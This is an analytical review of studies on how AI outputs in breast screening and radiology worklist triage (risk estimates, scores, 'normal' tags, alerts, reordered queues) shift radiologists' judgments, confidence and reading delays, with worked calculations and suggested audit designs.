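The BI-RADS category is convenient to check, but the patient's care depends on the recommendation that follows it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) tested the category and the recommendation separately with 20 residents (doctors training to be radiologists). The residents read 15 invented breast cases, each with a written description of the images and an AI's estimate of the cancer risk. Each case had two versions, one with a suitable estimate and one with an estimate 33 to 80 percentage points away from it. Each resident saw one version of each case, assigned a category and recommended annual screening, short-term follow-up, more imaging or a biopsy.

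When residents saw a wrong estimate, the share of correct categories fell from 72.7% to 62.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. The share of correct recommendations fell further, from 84.0% to 67.3%. Residents chose the right category in 93 of the 150 readings with a wrong estimate, but in 18 of those 93 (19.4%) they still recommended what the estimate implied. For example, a resident might correctly place a lump in category 4, see the AI's risk estimate of 20%, and recommend another scan in six months instead of a biopsy.

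A second radiologist who checked only the categories would have approved all 18. An AI can influence a decision after the step being checked, so the check has to include the final action. Asking residents whether they trusted the AI would not be enough either. Their median confidence in its estimates was 2 out of 5 when the estimates were wrong and 4 when they were right, so they often sensed a problem, but some followed the wrong estimates anyway. Legal risk may be one reason. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study told Kim and colleagues that this risk would make them feel compelled to follow up an AI's finding even if they doubted it.

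The 19.4% probably overstates the AI's contribution, because some residents would have paired a correct category with a wrong recommendation even without an AI estimate, and nobody worked without one for comparison. The paper also reports that the reverse, a wrong category with a correct recommendation, occurred in only 4.3% of evaluations, which is inconsistent with its totals. Residents made 101 correct recommendations after wrong estimates. At most 75 of those could have accompanied a correct category, so at least 26, or 17% of the 150 readings, accompanied a wrong one.

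### More confidence in the same answer

An AI can also affect how much checking a case gets without changing the category or the recommendation. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten residents read mammograms of 223 breasts, assigned categories, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Four weeks later, they saw the images again with their first answers and a commercial AI's findings, and could revise both the category and the confidence rating.

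The residents changed the category in 9.7% of 2,230 readings and their confidence in 19.2%. In 14.6% of readings, they changed only their confidence. They attributed 83% of these changes to trusting the AI over their first judgment, and 6% to the AI drawing their attention to something they had overlooked. When their confidence changed, it usually rose.

After the residents saw the AI's output, the share of their readings with a confidence of 4 or 5 grew from 70.0% to 81.3%, but exact agreement with two expert radiologists grew only from 46.6% to 47.6%. If a hospital sent every reading with a confidence of 3 or below to a senior colleague, the AI's output would have reduced the number sent from 668 to 418. That is more than a third fewer checks, although the residents' categories were hardly any closer to the experts'.

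No group did a second reading without AI, so some of the added confidence may have come from seeing the same images twice. Even so, a hospital that uses radiologists' confidence to decide what to check should record it before they see the AI's output.

### Whether experience justifies less checking

Checking senior radiologists less than junior ones makes sense if experience protects them from plausible AI mistakes. Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in Milan tested whether it does by shifting 30% of a real AI's categories by one, as AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms. When they saw the AI's suggestions first, they followed 36.1% of the wrong ones. When they answered first, they gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one in 33.9% of cases, so answering first gave them little protection. Both rates roughly halved when heatmaps showed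 which areas had influenced the AI, but the radiologists always saw the heatmaps in the last round, after reading the same mammograms twice. An earlier study by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues found no significant benefit from heatmaps, though its AI was simulated and a radiologist drew the heatmaps.

Several of these experiments do show an advantage for experienced readers:

| Study | What it counts | Least experienced | Most experienced |
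|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Correct categories after a wrong suggestion | 19.8% | 45.5% |
| Kim and colleagues | False alarms rated certainly absent | 23.3% | 63.3% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Correct recommendations after a wrong estimate | 45.3% | 89.3% |
| Milan study, in AuntMinnieEurope | Wrong suggestions followed when the AI came first | 41.7% | 30.0% |

Based on the first row's figures, some reduction in checking would be reasonable. If the AI is wrong on five mammograms in 100, inexperienced radiologists would misread about 4.0 of those five and very experienced ones about 2.7. If a second reader catches half of the errors in the mammograms they review, they could review all of the first group's mammograms and half of the second's, and about two of these errors per 100 mammograms would remain in each group.

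That calculation relies on five very experienced people, and the evidence that experience prevents missed cancers is mixed. Kim and colleagues tested only false alarms, and the clearest difference in bias between the groups in the 2023 mammogram experiment concerned categories that were too high. In the study by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, when the AI put the risk of a cancer too low, senior residents made the right recommendation 96% of the time and junior residents 48%. But they were reading written descriptions of the findings, so they could not overlook a tumour in an image. The screening readers in the study by Taib and colleagues did have to search images, and despite a median of 14 years' experience, they found far fewer of the cancers the AI had missed when they used it. The study had no junior group for comparison, so experience may have helped somewhat, but it was clearly not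 enough. A missed cancer usually does more harm than an unnecessary scan, so a hospital that checks senior radiologists less could be letting through the more harmful kind of error.

The studies also define experience differently. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues counted residents as advanced if they were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast imaging. Wrong estimates barely affected these residents, whereas radiologists with 15 years of practice lost 37 points in the experiment with real images. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues measured experience by how often and how recently people read mammograms, and found no significant difference in errors. Years of practice may not identify the specialists either. Hall (2026), in *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists*, describes a study in which general radiologists had a median of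 19 years' experience and breast specialists had 11, so a rule based on years would have led to more checking of the specialists.

Testing each radiologist with planted errors would be more direct, but a short test is too imprecise. Someone who resists 45% of wrong suggestions in the long run could easily resist from three to eight out of 12. The radiologist's confidence in each case may be a better guide. Residents in the study by Cîrlig and colleagues later changed 27% of the categories they had assigned with a confidence of 2, and 3.6% of those they had assigned with a confidence of 5. A department could concentrate its checks on cases where the radiologist, whether junior or senior, was unsure before seeing the AI's output. It could also check a random sample of the confident readings, to catch mistakes there.

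## Two breast screening programmes in which AI changes how closely people read

In many European breast screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, however confident the first one is. This is called double reading. If either radiologist finds the mammogram suspicious, they may discuss it with colleagues at a consensus meeting. If the suspicion remains, the programme recalls the woman for more tests, such as an ultrasound scan.

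The second reading catches some cancers that the first missed, but it doubles the work. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) gives figures from six German sites, where pairs of radiologists read the mammograms of 15,356 women without seeing any AI output. An AI system analysed the same mammograms separately. Together, the radiologists and the AI found 115 cancers. The average radiologist found about 76% of these, and the pairs found 91%.

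Cancers that both readers miss may later appear as interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next scheduled screening. Some of these tumours were visible on the mammogram, but others were hidden or grew afterwards, so even perfect readers could not reduce the interval cancer rate to zero. If the rate rises after a programme changes how people read mammograms, the change may well have done harm, but it takes about two years to find out.

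### A score that sets the number of readers

Researchers in Sweden tested whether an AI could identify which mammograms need a second reader. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), they randomly assigned 105,934 women either to ordinary double reading or to a procedure using Transpara, a commercial AI system. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* that Transpara gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, which made up 7.2% of the total.

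Readers saw the score in their list of cases and beside the image. For scores of 8 and above, the system could mark suspicious spots, but the researchers asked readers to turn the marks on only after they had looked through the images. They also asked readers to recall every woman in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

| Result | AI group | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
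| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI procedure cut the number of readings by 44%, but the saving in working time is more modest. According to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, a study of Norwegian breast centres, a screening reading takes 30 to 60 seconds, and halving the number of readings has only a low to moderate effect on radiologists' total workload. At that speed, the 48,444 readings saved in Sweden come to between 400 and 800 hours over 20 months. Hernström and colleagues did not measure reading time, and the saving would be smaller if radiologists took longer over a mammogram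 that nobody else was going to read.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that the interval cancer rate was 12% lower in the AI group. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the count, but the statistics don't establish a reduction. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, describes the reduction as nonsignificant.

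The researchers had designed the trial to answer the narrower question of whether they could rule out a 20% rise in interval cancers, or about 35 more per 100,000 women. They decided in advance that if they could, they would count the AI procedure as no worse than double reading. The trial narrowly met that standard. Anyone who considers a smaller rise unacceptable would need a larger trial to rule it out.

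The difference in sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening found, is statistically significant. Screening found 338 of 420 cancers in the AI group and 262 of 355 in the other group. But a programme can raise its sensitivity without preventing any interval cancers, if it finds tumours that would otherwise have been found at a later screening or never. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra tumours were probably of this kind.

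Finding a tumour one screening round earlier may save a life, but some tumours would never have caused symptoms, and finding those leads to needless treatment. Hernström and colleagues found that most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours and that the number of low-grade tumours still confined to the milk ducts did not rise, which suggests a real benefit. But the largest increase among invasive tumours was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100, and those are the least likely to be dangerous.

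Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was the same in both groups, so the AI procedure found more cancers without recalling many more healthy women.

### Fewer readers or a visible score

MASAI compared two whole procedures. Most mammograms in the AI group had no second reader, but the readers also had the AI's scores and marks, and an instruction about the riskiest 1%. Dropping most of the second readings might have lost 30 cancers while the AI's output added 106, or it might have lost none while the output added 76. The trial's total would be the same either way. A programme considering a second reader for mammograms with a score of 9 needs to know which possibility is closer to the truth.

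The researchers deliberately showed readers the score to create what Hernström and colleagues call a "beneficial bias". Knowing that cancer is rare among low-scoring mammograms and more common among high-scoring ones should help readers raise fewer false alarms in the first group and overlook fewer tumours in the second. This anchoring helps when the score is right, but when the AI gives a cancer a low score, it makes the only reader less likely to find it. Taib and colleagues' experiment with British screening readers points to the same danger.

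Lehnen and colleagues used a version of Transpara that, according to its maker, has the same algorithm as MASAI's, so their results give some idea of how often a cancer gets a low score. The AI missed 13 of the 115 cancers. Under MASAI's rules, 12 of those 13 would have gone to a single reader. Four had scores of 7 or below, so that reader would have seen a low-risk score and no marks. Three of those four were triple-negative cancers, which tend to be aggressive.

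MASAI's readers did not simply obey the AI. Despite the instruction, they recalled only 39% of the 655 women in the highest-risk group. But like any agreement rate, this figure doesn't show how much the AI contributed.

The AI's influence may also have changed during the trial. In Sánchez's interim results, which cover the first 80,000 women, screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. The final rates were 6.4 and 5.0, which implies roughly 7.2 and 4.5 among the last 26,000 women. Hernström and colleagues suggest that readers got used to the AI and perhaps trusted it more, but the change could also be due to chance, since the rate shifted in the group without AI too. If trust did grow, readers may also have become more willing to accept the AI's mistakes, so measuring its influence once at the start would not be enough.

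To separate the effects, researchers would need at least four groups, covering each combination of one or two readers and visible or hidden AI output. They could study the effect of visibility more cheaply outside the clinic. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, three radiologists assessed mammograms in two sessions six weeks apart, one without AI and one with its scores and marks. This design keeps the number of readers constant but can't separate the effect of the scores from that of the marks. Radiologists may also behave differently when no patient's care depends on their answer.

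### An alert after the reader has decided

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes a different arrangement at 12 German screening sites. The study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women, and two radiologists read every mammogram. For each reading, the radiologist chose either their usual software or a viewer with AI from the Berlin company Vara. The AI group consisted of the 260,739 women for whom at least one reader used Vara's viewer.

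The AI tags mammograms it rates as clearly unsuspicious as "normal", and readers see this tag in their list before they open the images. For the 1.5% it rates most suspicious, it shows an alert only if the reader has judged the mammogram unsuspicious. The alert highlights the area the AI rated as suspicious, and the reader then decides whether to change the judgment. The remaining mammograms get neither a tag nor an alert.

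The alert therefore works like an answer-first protocol, and the software can log what happens after it appears.

| Step | Women in the AI group |
|---|---|
| The AI rated the mammogram highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| A reader judged it unsuspicious and saw the alert | 2,233 |
| The reader accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| The programme then recalled the woman | 541 |
| Doctors diagnosed breast cancer | 204 |

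Readers rejected slightly more than half of the alerts they saw, and one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. The figure of 204 cancers is an upper bound on the number that the alerts added. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers "would have been missed otherwise", but each mammogram had another reader. If one radiologist overlooks a lump and changes the judgment after seeing the alert, while the other spots the same lump in ordinary software, the case would have gone to the consensus meeting anyway, but the cancer still counts towards the 204.

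The alerts could have added far fewer than 204 cancers. At the sites Lehnen and colleagues studied, the AI flagged 23 cancers that the average reader missed, and the other reader found about 13 of them. If other readers in PRAIM would have found the same share, the alerts added about 90 cancers. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different AI systems. As with any answer-first protocol, the first judgments may also be less careful than unaided ones, in which case readers working without AI would have found some of the 204 themselves.

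The German programme should be able to make a better estimate from its own records. For 152,970 women in the AI group, only one reader used Vara's viewer. The other reader's report shows whether that reader would have sent the case to the consensus meeting without an alert. Where both readers used the viewer, the programme would need the judgment each reader made before the alert.

Lehnen and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding the AI's output from both radiologists until the consensus meeting. Using the AI led to the detection of ten cancers that neither radiologist had flagged, but it also added 861 cases to the meetings and led to 149 more recalls. Nine of the ten cancers were invasive, and all nine were of a type that usually grows slowly, so the count alone may overstate the benefit.

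### Who chose to use the AI

PRAIM's comparison between its two groups is less direct than MASAI's, because radiologists chose when to use the AI and could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read the mammograms tagged normal in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the usual software could enlarge all four images at once and Vara's viewer at first could not. This put more healthy women in the AI group and more women with cancer in the control group.

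Eisemann and colleagues learned of the habit while collecting data and replaced their planned analysis with one that accounts for which radiologists read the mammogram and whether the AI tagged it. The new analysis gives the most weight to cases that were about as likely to end up in either group. Before adjustment, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.0 in the control group. After adjustment, the rates were 6.7 and 5.7, and the recall rate was about the same in both groups.

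The adjusted gain is one cancer per 1,000 women, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 1.7. The 204 cancers that followed an accepted alert equal 0.8 per 1,000, and the rough estimate of 90 equals about 0.3. The alerts may therefore explain most of the gain or only about a third of it. The rest could come from the tag redirecting readers' attention, from differences that the adjustment missed, or from chance.

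Vara, which had a stake in the results, funded the study and helped design it, interpret the data and write the paper. Three authors were Vara employees with stock options, and five others were Vara customers who took part as radiologists. The study's lead investigator, Alexander Katalinic of the University of Lübeck, received consulting and speaker fees from the company. Two authors who declared no ties to Vara did the statistical analysis, and two of the Vara employees reviewed it. The researchers published the anonymized data and the code, so others can test whether the result depends on the adjustment.

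### A tag before the reader starts

Radiologists who used Vara's viewer spent an average of 39 seconds on each tagged mammogram and 67 seconds on each untagged one. This difference doesn't show how much time the tag saved, although Vara's own account, *PRAIM*, presents it as one of the study's main findings on workload. Tagged mammograms are easier, so radiologists would probably read them faster even without a tag, and the researchers could not measure reading times in the usual software for comparison.

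A site could find out by hiding the tag on a random tenth of the mammograms that qualify for it. If readers took 39 seconds with the tag and 55 seconds without it, the tag would account for 16 seconds of the 28-second difference, and the other 12 would reflect easier images. The site would also have to mix these mammograms with the others, or a reader could guess the tag from a mammogram's place in the list.

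The tag could affect what readers find as well as how fast they work. PRAIM offers a rough comparison, because the AI also assessed the control group's mammograms. Eisemann and colleagues' counts give these rates for every 1,000 mammograms that the AI considered normal:

| Outcome | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus meeting | 51.9 | 50.9 |
| Recall | 12.3 | 10.8 |
| Biopsy | 0.53 | 0.80 |
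| Cancer found | 0.13 | 0.23 |

In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers in mammograms tagged "normal". At the control group's rate, they would have found 36. The shortfall is weak evidence that the tag made radiologists read less carefully. The numbers are small enough that chance could plausibly explain the difference, and the rates are not adjusted for which radiologists read the mammograms. Some radiologists in the control group had seen the tag in the list before they switched software, which could have hidden part of its effect.

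Eisemann and colleagues suggest that automation bias from the tag may be useful because it discourages radiologists from recalling healthy women. The table doesn't support this, since radiologists recalled slightly more of the women with tagged mammograms in the AI group than in the control group. Only random withholding would settle either question.

The 20 cancers also don't show how many other cancers radiologists missed after seeing the tag. To find out, the programme would have to match interval cancers to the tags on the earlier mammograms. Eisemann and colleagues planned to study interval cancers after two to three years.

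### If nobody read the tagged mammograms

Eisemann and colleagues also modelled a programme in which nobody reads mammograms tagged "normal". This would remove 56.7% of the reading work. The estimated detection rate would still be 16.7% higher than in the control group, almost the same as the 17.6% gain with full reading, and the recall rate would be 15% lower. The detection rate barely changes because only 20 of the AI group's 1,679 cancers were in mammograms tagged "normal".

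If both readers took the average reading time, they spent about 3,400 hours on the tagged mammograms, or roughly 170 hours for each of the 20 cancers found. They spent about two and a half hours per cancer on the other mammograms. For each cancer found, the programme recalled 95 women with tagged mammograms, compared with about six among the rest. Radiologists could probably find more cancers by spending some of those 3,400 hours on other mammograms, or on women who already have symptoms.

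The weakness in this argument is that readers could see the tag when they found the 20 cancers. If the tag made them expect to find nothing and read less carefully, a programme might stop the readings for finding too few cancers, when the tag was part of the reason. Before dropping the readings, the programme should measure what radiologists find in the same kind of mammogram when the tag is hidden.

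Studies that simulate such a change from old records can't resolve this. In *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026) pooled 13 studies and found that AI triage cut initial readings by 44% to 70% with no loss of detection. Most were retrospective simulations, which combine the AI's scores with judgments radiologists had already made. These simulations therefore leave out any influence the AI would have on how radiologists read the remaining mammograms.

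A more cautious option is to keep one reader for tagged mammograms. Inside Precision Medicine reports that Katalinic, PRAIM's lead investigator, thinks AI could replace at least one reader, though perhaps only for these mammograms. In Lehnen and colleagues' data, the average reader found eight or nine of the 13 cancers that the AI missed, or about 65%. At that rate, one reader would find 13 of PRAIM's 20 cancers. Removing the other reader would save about 1,700 hours, but seven cancers would be missed, or about one for every 240 hours saved.

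### Records for deciding how much to read

Similar arithmetic suggests that MASAI may have set the wrong threshold for a second reading. It assigned one reader to each mammogram with a score from 1 to 9. Among the cancers that Lehnen and colleagues' AI missed, eight had a score of 9 and four had a score of 7 or below. Suppose each score covers about a tenth of mammograms, as in Transpara's design, and a second reader adds 35% of the cancers in each group. A second reader would then find one more cancer for every 550 mammograms with a score of 9, but one for about every 7,800 with a score from 1 to 7. At 30 to 60 seconds per reading, each extra cancer would take 5 to 9 hours of work to find in the first group and 65 to 130 hours in the second.

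These estimates depend on just 12 cancers, but MASAI could provide better ones with little extra work. The researchers did not run the AI on the control group's mammograms during the trial, but they could do so now and compare the two groups' screen-detected and interval cancers at each score. If women with a score of 9 had more interval cancers after the AI procedure than after double reading, that would be a reason to restore their second reader. The whole trial had only 175 interval cancers, so a small difference at a single score could go unnoticed, and several programmes might have to combine their data to detect it.

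This comparison still would not separate the effect of having no second reader from the effect of showing the score. Lund University says that many Swedish regions have begun to introduce AI-supported screening, and they could study the two effects during the rollout. For a random share of mammograms with a score of 9, they could add a second reader who sees neither the score nor the first reader's report. For another random share, they could hide the score from the first reader. The software should also save the first reader's judgment before the marks appear, so that the regions can count how often the reader then changes it.

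In Germany, the most useful new data would come from hiding the "normal" tag on a random sample of mammograms. A few thousand mammograms could be enough to show whether the tag changes reading time by ten seconds. Far more would be needed to show whether it makes radiologists miss cancers, because they found only about one cancer in every 4,300 tagged mammograms in PRAIM's control group. If hiding the tag on 100,000 mammograms led radiologists to find 23 cancers instead of 13, the difference could still be due to chance. The programme could measure the time saved within weeks, but it would need several years of data, or many sites, to measure any harm.

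## Reading lists that an AI has sorted

Hospital radiologists read scans from a queue called a worklist, often in order of arrival. They can usually leave a screening mammogram for a day, but not a scan of a blocked artery in the brain. Triage software analyses each scan as it joins the queue and moves suspected emergencies to the top. Some products only notify the radiologist and don't change the order.

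Reordering the reading list seems to save much more time than passive notices do. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of Momin and colleagues' systematic review of 38 studies. Reordering the list cut turnaround time, the time until a scan has a report, by 43.7%, while passive notices cut it by 7.6%. The average saving was 4.3 minutes for brain bleeds, 12.3 for clots in the lung, 20.5 for strokes and 29.7 for chest diseases. Hospitals that reorder their lists may differ in other ways from those that use notices, so the ordering may not explain the whole gap. Unless radiologists also read faster, sorting a list can shorten the wait for some patients only by lengthening it for others.

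### Forty scans and one miss

Suppose a radiologist has 40 scans to read at three minutes each, and four of them are urgent. The AI flags eight scans, including three of the four urgent ones, and puts them first.

| Scans | Number | Urgent | Average time until the radiologist finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 3 | 13.5 minutes |
| Not flagged | 32 | 1 | 73.5 minutes |
| Any scan in an unsorted list | 40 | 4 | 61.5 minutes |

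The average time for the four urgent scans falls from 61.5 minutes to 28.5, so the software does more good than harm. But the urgent scan it missed is read 12 minutes later on average than it would be in an unsorted list. Even if the radiologist reads that scan correctly, the AI's mistake has made the patient wait longer. On average, four of the eight flagged scans arrived after the missed one and were moved ahead of it, and each added three minutes. Five of the eight flags were false alarms, so false alarms account for 7.5 of the 12 minutes.

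Cotena, Ayobi and colleagues write in *Enhancing Radiologist Efficiency with AI* (2024) that the risk of death from an aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, rises by 1% to 2% per hour during the first day. If those are percentage points, even a twelve-minute delay adds 0.2 to 0.4 points to the risk.

The radiologist's report would not show any of this. Its wording would be the same whether the radiologist wrote it after 20 minutes or 80, and it contains no AI suggestion to compare with the conclusion. A timestamp shows when the radiologist read the images, but not when they would have read them without the AI.

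The log of the whole list is more useful. If it records when each scan arrived and when a radiologist opened it, the hospital can reconstruct the unsorted order and estimate how far the AI moved each scan. The AI's effect on waiting times is therefore easier to estimate than its effect on a judgment. Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration make a similar comparison between sorted and unsorted order in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025). They put every simulated scan into two queues at once, one sorted by AI and one in order of arrival.

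### Queues that keep filling

New scans keep arriving in a working department, so flagged scans can repeatedly overtake the same unflagged one. *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence* (Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues, 2020) simulated about a million chest X-rays using arrival and reporting times from a Hamburg hospital. The AI looked for eight findings, the most urgent being a collapsed lung. It cut the average turnaround for collapsed lungs from 80 minutes to 36, but their longest turnaround rose from 890 minutes to 1,178.

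The AI missed 18% of the collapsed lungs. When the researchers adjusted it to miss only 5%, it wrongly flagged 20% of the X-rays without a collapsed lung, up from 5%, and the longest turnaround rose further, to 1,293 minutes. Moving any X-ray to the front once it had waited for a set time worked better. This reduced the longest turnaround to 979 minutes and raised the average by only three minutes.

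The longest turnaround was for a single patient, and the averages are more reassuring. Even with a perfect AI, the average turnaround for collapsed lungs would have been 30 minutes. If the flagged cases averaged at least that long, the missed ones averaged about an hour at most, which is still less than without AI. Many of the patients whose collapsed lung was missed presumably had another finding, such as fluid around the lung, that moved their X-ray up the list.

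Software that looks for only one condition cannot flag patients with another, who may wait longer as a result. Mastrianni and colleagues modelled a tool that flags blocked brain arteries in a queue that also contains bleeds beneath the skull. At the setting that saved the most time for patients with a blocked artery, those with a bleed waited up to about 15 minutes longer. At a setting with many more false alarms, the delay reached about 50 minutes. A hospital that counts only the blocked arteries the AI missed would overlook this harm, because the tool does not look for bleeds.

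### Delays in practice

Few studies report what happens to missed cases. Cotena and colleagues had three radiologists read 95 scans that all became available at once, as in the example with 40 scans. Thirty-five showed an aortic dissection. When the AI ordered the scans, the average time until a radiologist had assessed a dissection fell from 15.8 minutes to 5.1, but that figure covers only the 33 dissections that the AI caught.

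The other two would have been somewhere among the remaining 62 scans. At the radiologists' original speed of 21 seconds per scan, they would have reached a missed dissection after about 23 minutes on average, compared with 17 in an unsorted list. With the AI they took 14 seconds per scan, which lowers the estimate to about 15 minutes. But they had read the same scans a month earlier, so some of that speedup may not carry over to new patients.

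*Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) compared 11,252 scans from before and after a Chicago hospital introduced software that flags clots in the lung. For patients with a clot, average turnaround fell from 68.9 minutes to 46.7 during working hours. At other times it fell only from 44.8 to 42.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Scans arrived less often then, so the queue to reorder was probably shorter. *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023), which sets out an earlier FDA model, also concludes that triage helps most in busy, short-staffed departments. However, AuntMinnie's *Does AI actually improve radiologists' diagnostic performance for ICH?* reports a study in which triage for brain bleeds did not improve turnaround times.

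Thompson and colleagues' averages combine flagged and missed clots. At its stated sensitivity, the software would have missed about 100 of the 1,060 clots in the second period. Some indirect evidence suggests that patients with missed clots did not wait many hours. During working hours, the slowest 2.5% of scans with a clot took more than 425 minutes before the software arrived and more than 199 afterwards. Long delays for missed clots would have raised the second figure. But other things changed between the two periods, and the researchers excluded almost a third of the original scans because the timestamps put the report before the end of the scan.

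A randomized trial in England gives a better test of the ordering itself. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) randomly switched AI prioritization on or off each day at five hospital trusts. Radiologists and reporting radiographers could see the AI's marks on both kinds of day, which separated the effect of the order from that of the marks. The trial covered 93,326 chest X-rays requested by family doctors and other primary care staff.

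The median time to a report fell from 47 hours to 34. Some of that difference may be due to the study's design, because flagged X-rays from later days could overtake those still queued from days without prioritization. The faster reports made no measurable difference to patients' care. The median time to a CT scan was 53 days in both groups, and the median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with prioritization and 46 without. Woznitza and colleagues suggest that the hospitals lacked the capacity to report immediately and arrange the next tests quickly. If a gain of 13 hours makes no difference there, a similar delay to a cancer the AI misses probably makes little difference either, though that reasoning would not apply to a stroke.

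The trial also provides some data on cancers the AI missed. Among patients whose radiology report noted an abnormality, the median time to diagnosis was 50 days for the 22 whose X-rays the AI had classified as normal and 38 days for the 450 it had classified as abnormal. The difference could be due to chance. The researchers also pooled days with and without prioritization, so even a real difference might only mean that the AI tends to miss cancers that take longer to diagnose.

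A hospital's reading list may already be sorted by urgency before AI is used, because doctors mark some requests as urgent, and they make mistakes too. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies*, a study in Wales, six of 40 cancers were in the routine queue, where the median wait at one site was 26 working days. In a simulation, the AI prioritized all 40. So a hospital should compare the AI's order with the one it used before.

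### How common disease is in the list

Sorting can also change how people read the scans, because disease is more common in one part of the list than in another. In the example, 10% of the 40 scans are urgent, including 37.5% of the flagged scans and 3% of the rest. Suppose an image looks 15 times more typical of an emergency than of a harmless condition. Multiplying 15 by the prior odds, as in the earlier anchoring formula, gives odds of an emergency of 9 to 1 among the flagged scans, 1.7 to 1 in an unsorted list, and about 1 to 2 among the unflagged scans. Someone who reports whichever seems more likely would call the same image an emergency in the first two lists and harmless in the third.

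As with the visible risk scores in the Swedish screening trial, this shift helps when the AI is right. But when the AI misses an emergency, that patient's reading is both later and more sceptical.

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* suggests how much prevalence can shift readers' decisions. Three radiologists read mammograms from 758 women screened in Sweden, half of whom had a cancer diagnosis within two years. Nobody told the radiologists the proportion. They used double reading and consensus discussions, as in ordinary screening. The table compares their decisions with those made when the women were originally screened.

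| Reading | Women with cancer recalled, of 379 | Healthy women recalled, of 379 |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 232 | 6 |
| Study, without AI | 307 | 124 |
| Study, with AI | 284 | 53 |

The researchers think that the radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was and became more willing to recall women. Other differences probably contributed, since the original readers were different people, knew about symptoms and earlier biopsies, and were deciding about real patients. A lower threshold for recall also can't explain everything. Under a standard statistical model, readers as good as the original ones would have found about 98% of the cancers if they had accepted as many false alarms as the study's radiologists, who found 81%. The study's radiologists had no earlier mammograms for comparison, which may have made the task harder.

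The researchers had set the AI's threshold to match radiologists in ordinary screening, so it flagged fewer mammograms than the radiologists in the study did. Seeing its output moved their decisions part of the way back toward ordinary screening. They recalled 71 fewer healthy women, but they also missed 39 cancers they had found without the AI and found only 16 new ones.

A scan that an AI has moved down sits among scans with unusually little cancer, but nobody in this study read a list like that. The researchers expect such a list to have the opposite effect, with fewer false alarms and more missed cancers. The lower detection rate for mammograms tagged "normal" in the German screening study is consistent with this, but could also be due to chance.

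### Checking the order

The easiest check is to compare delays for urgent cases that the AI flagged with delays for those it missed, using the final diagnosis to decide which cases were urgent. The gap between the two overstates how much the AI delayed the missed cases, because it includes the time that flagged cases gained. In the example, the gap is 60 minutes, of which 12 are the delay to the missed scan and 48 are time that the flagged scans gained. The hospital should therefore compare each group's delays with what they would have been without the AI's sorting.

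Estimating the delay to missed emergencies doesn't require waiting for many of them to occur. A missed emergency waits like any other unflagged scan until someone opens it, so the average delay to all unflagged scans is a good estimate of the delay to the missed ones. The English trial could estimate this delay precisely by comparing reporting times for X-rays that the AI called normal on days with and without prioritization.

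Delays don't show whether radiologists also become less careful further down the list. To find out, the hospital could move random unflagged scans forward and hide the flags. If the radiologist with 40 scans read two of these mixed in with the eight flagged ones, the flagged scans would have been read after an average of 16.5 minutes instead of 13.5. The hospital could then compare how often radiologists catch emergencies the AI missed in the scans it moved forward and in the unflagged scans it left in place. It would need a second reader or the patients' later records to find out what the radiologists overlooked.

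This would take a lot of scans. Suppose radiologists catch 90% of the emergencies the AI missed when those scans are near the top of the list, and 80% when they are further down. The hospital would need about 200 of these emergencies in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If one in every 32 unflagged scans shows an emergency, the hospital would have to pull forward about 6,400 scans, or two from each of 3,200 lists. A large hospital network could manage this, but a single department probably couldn't.

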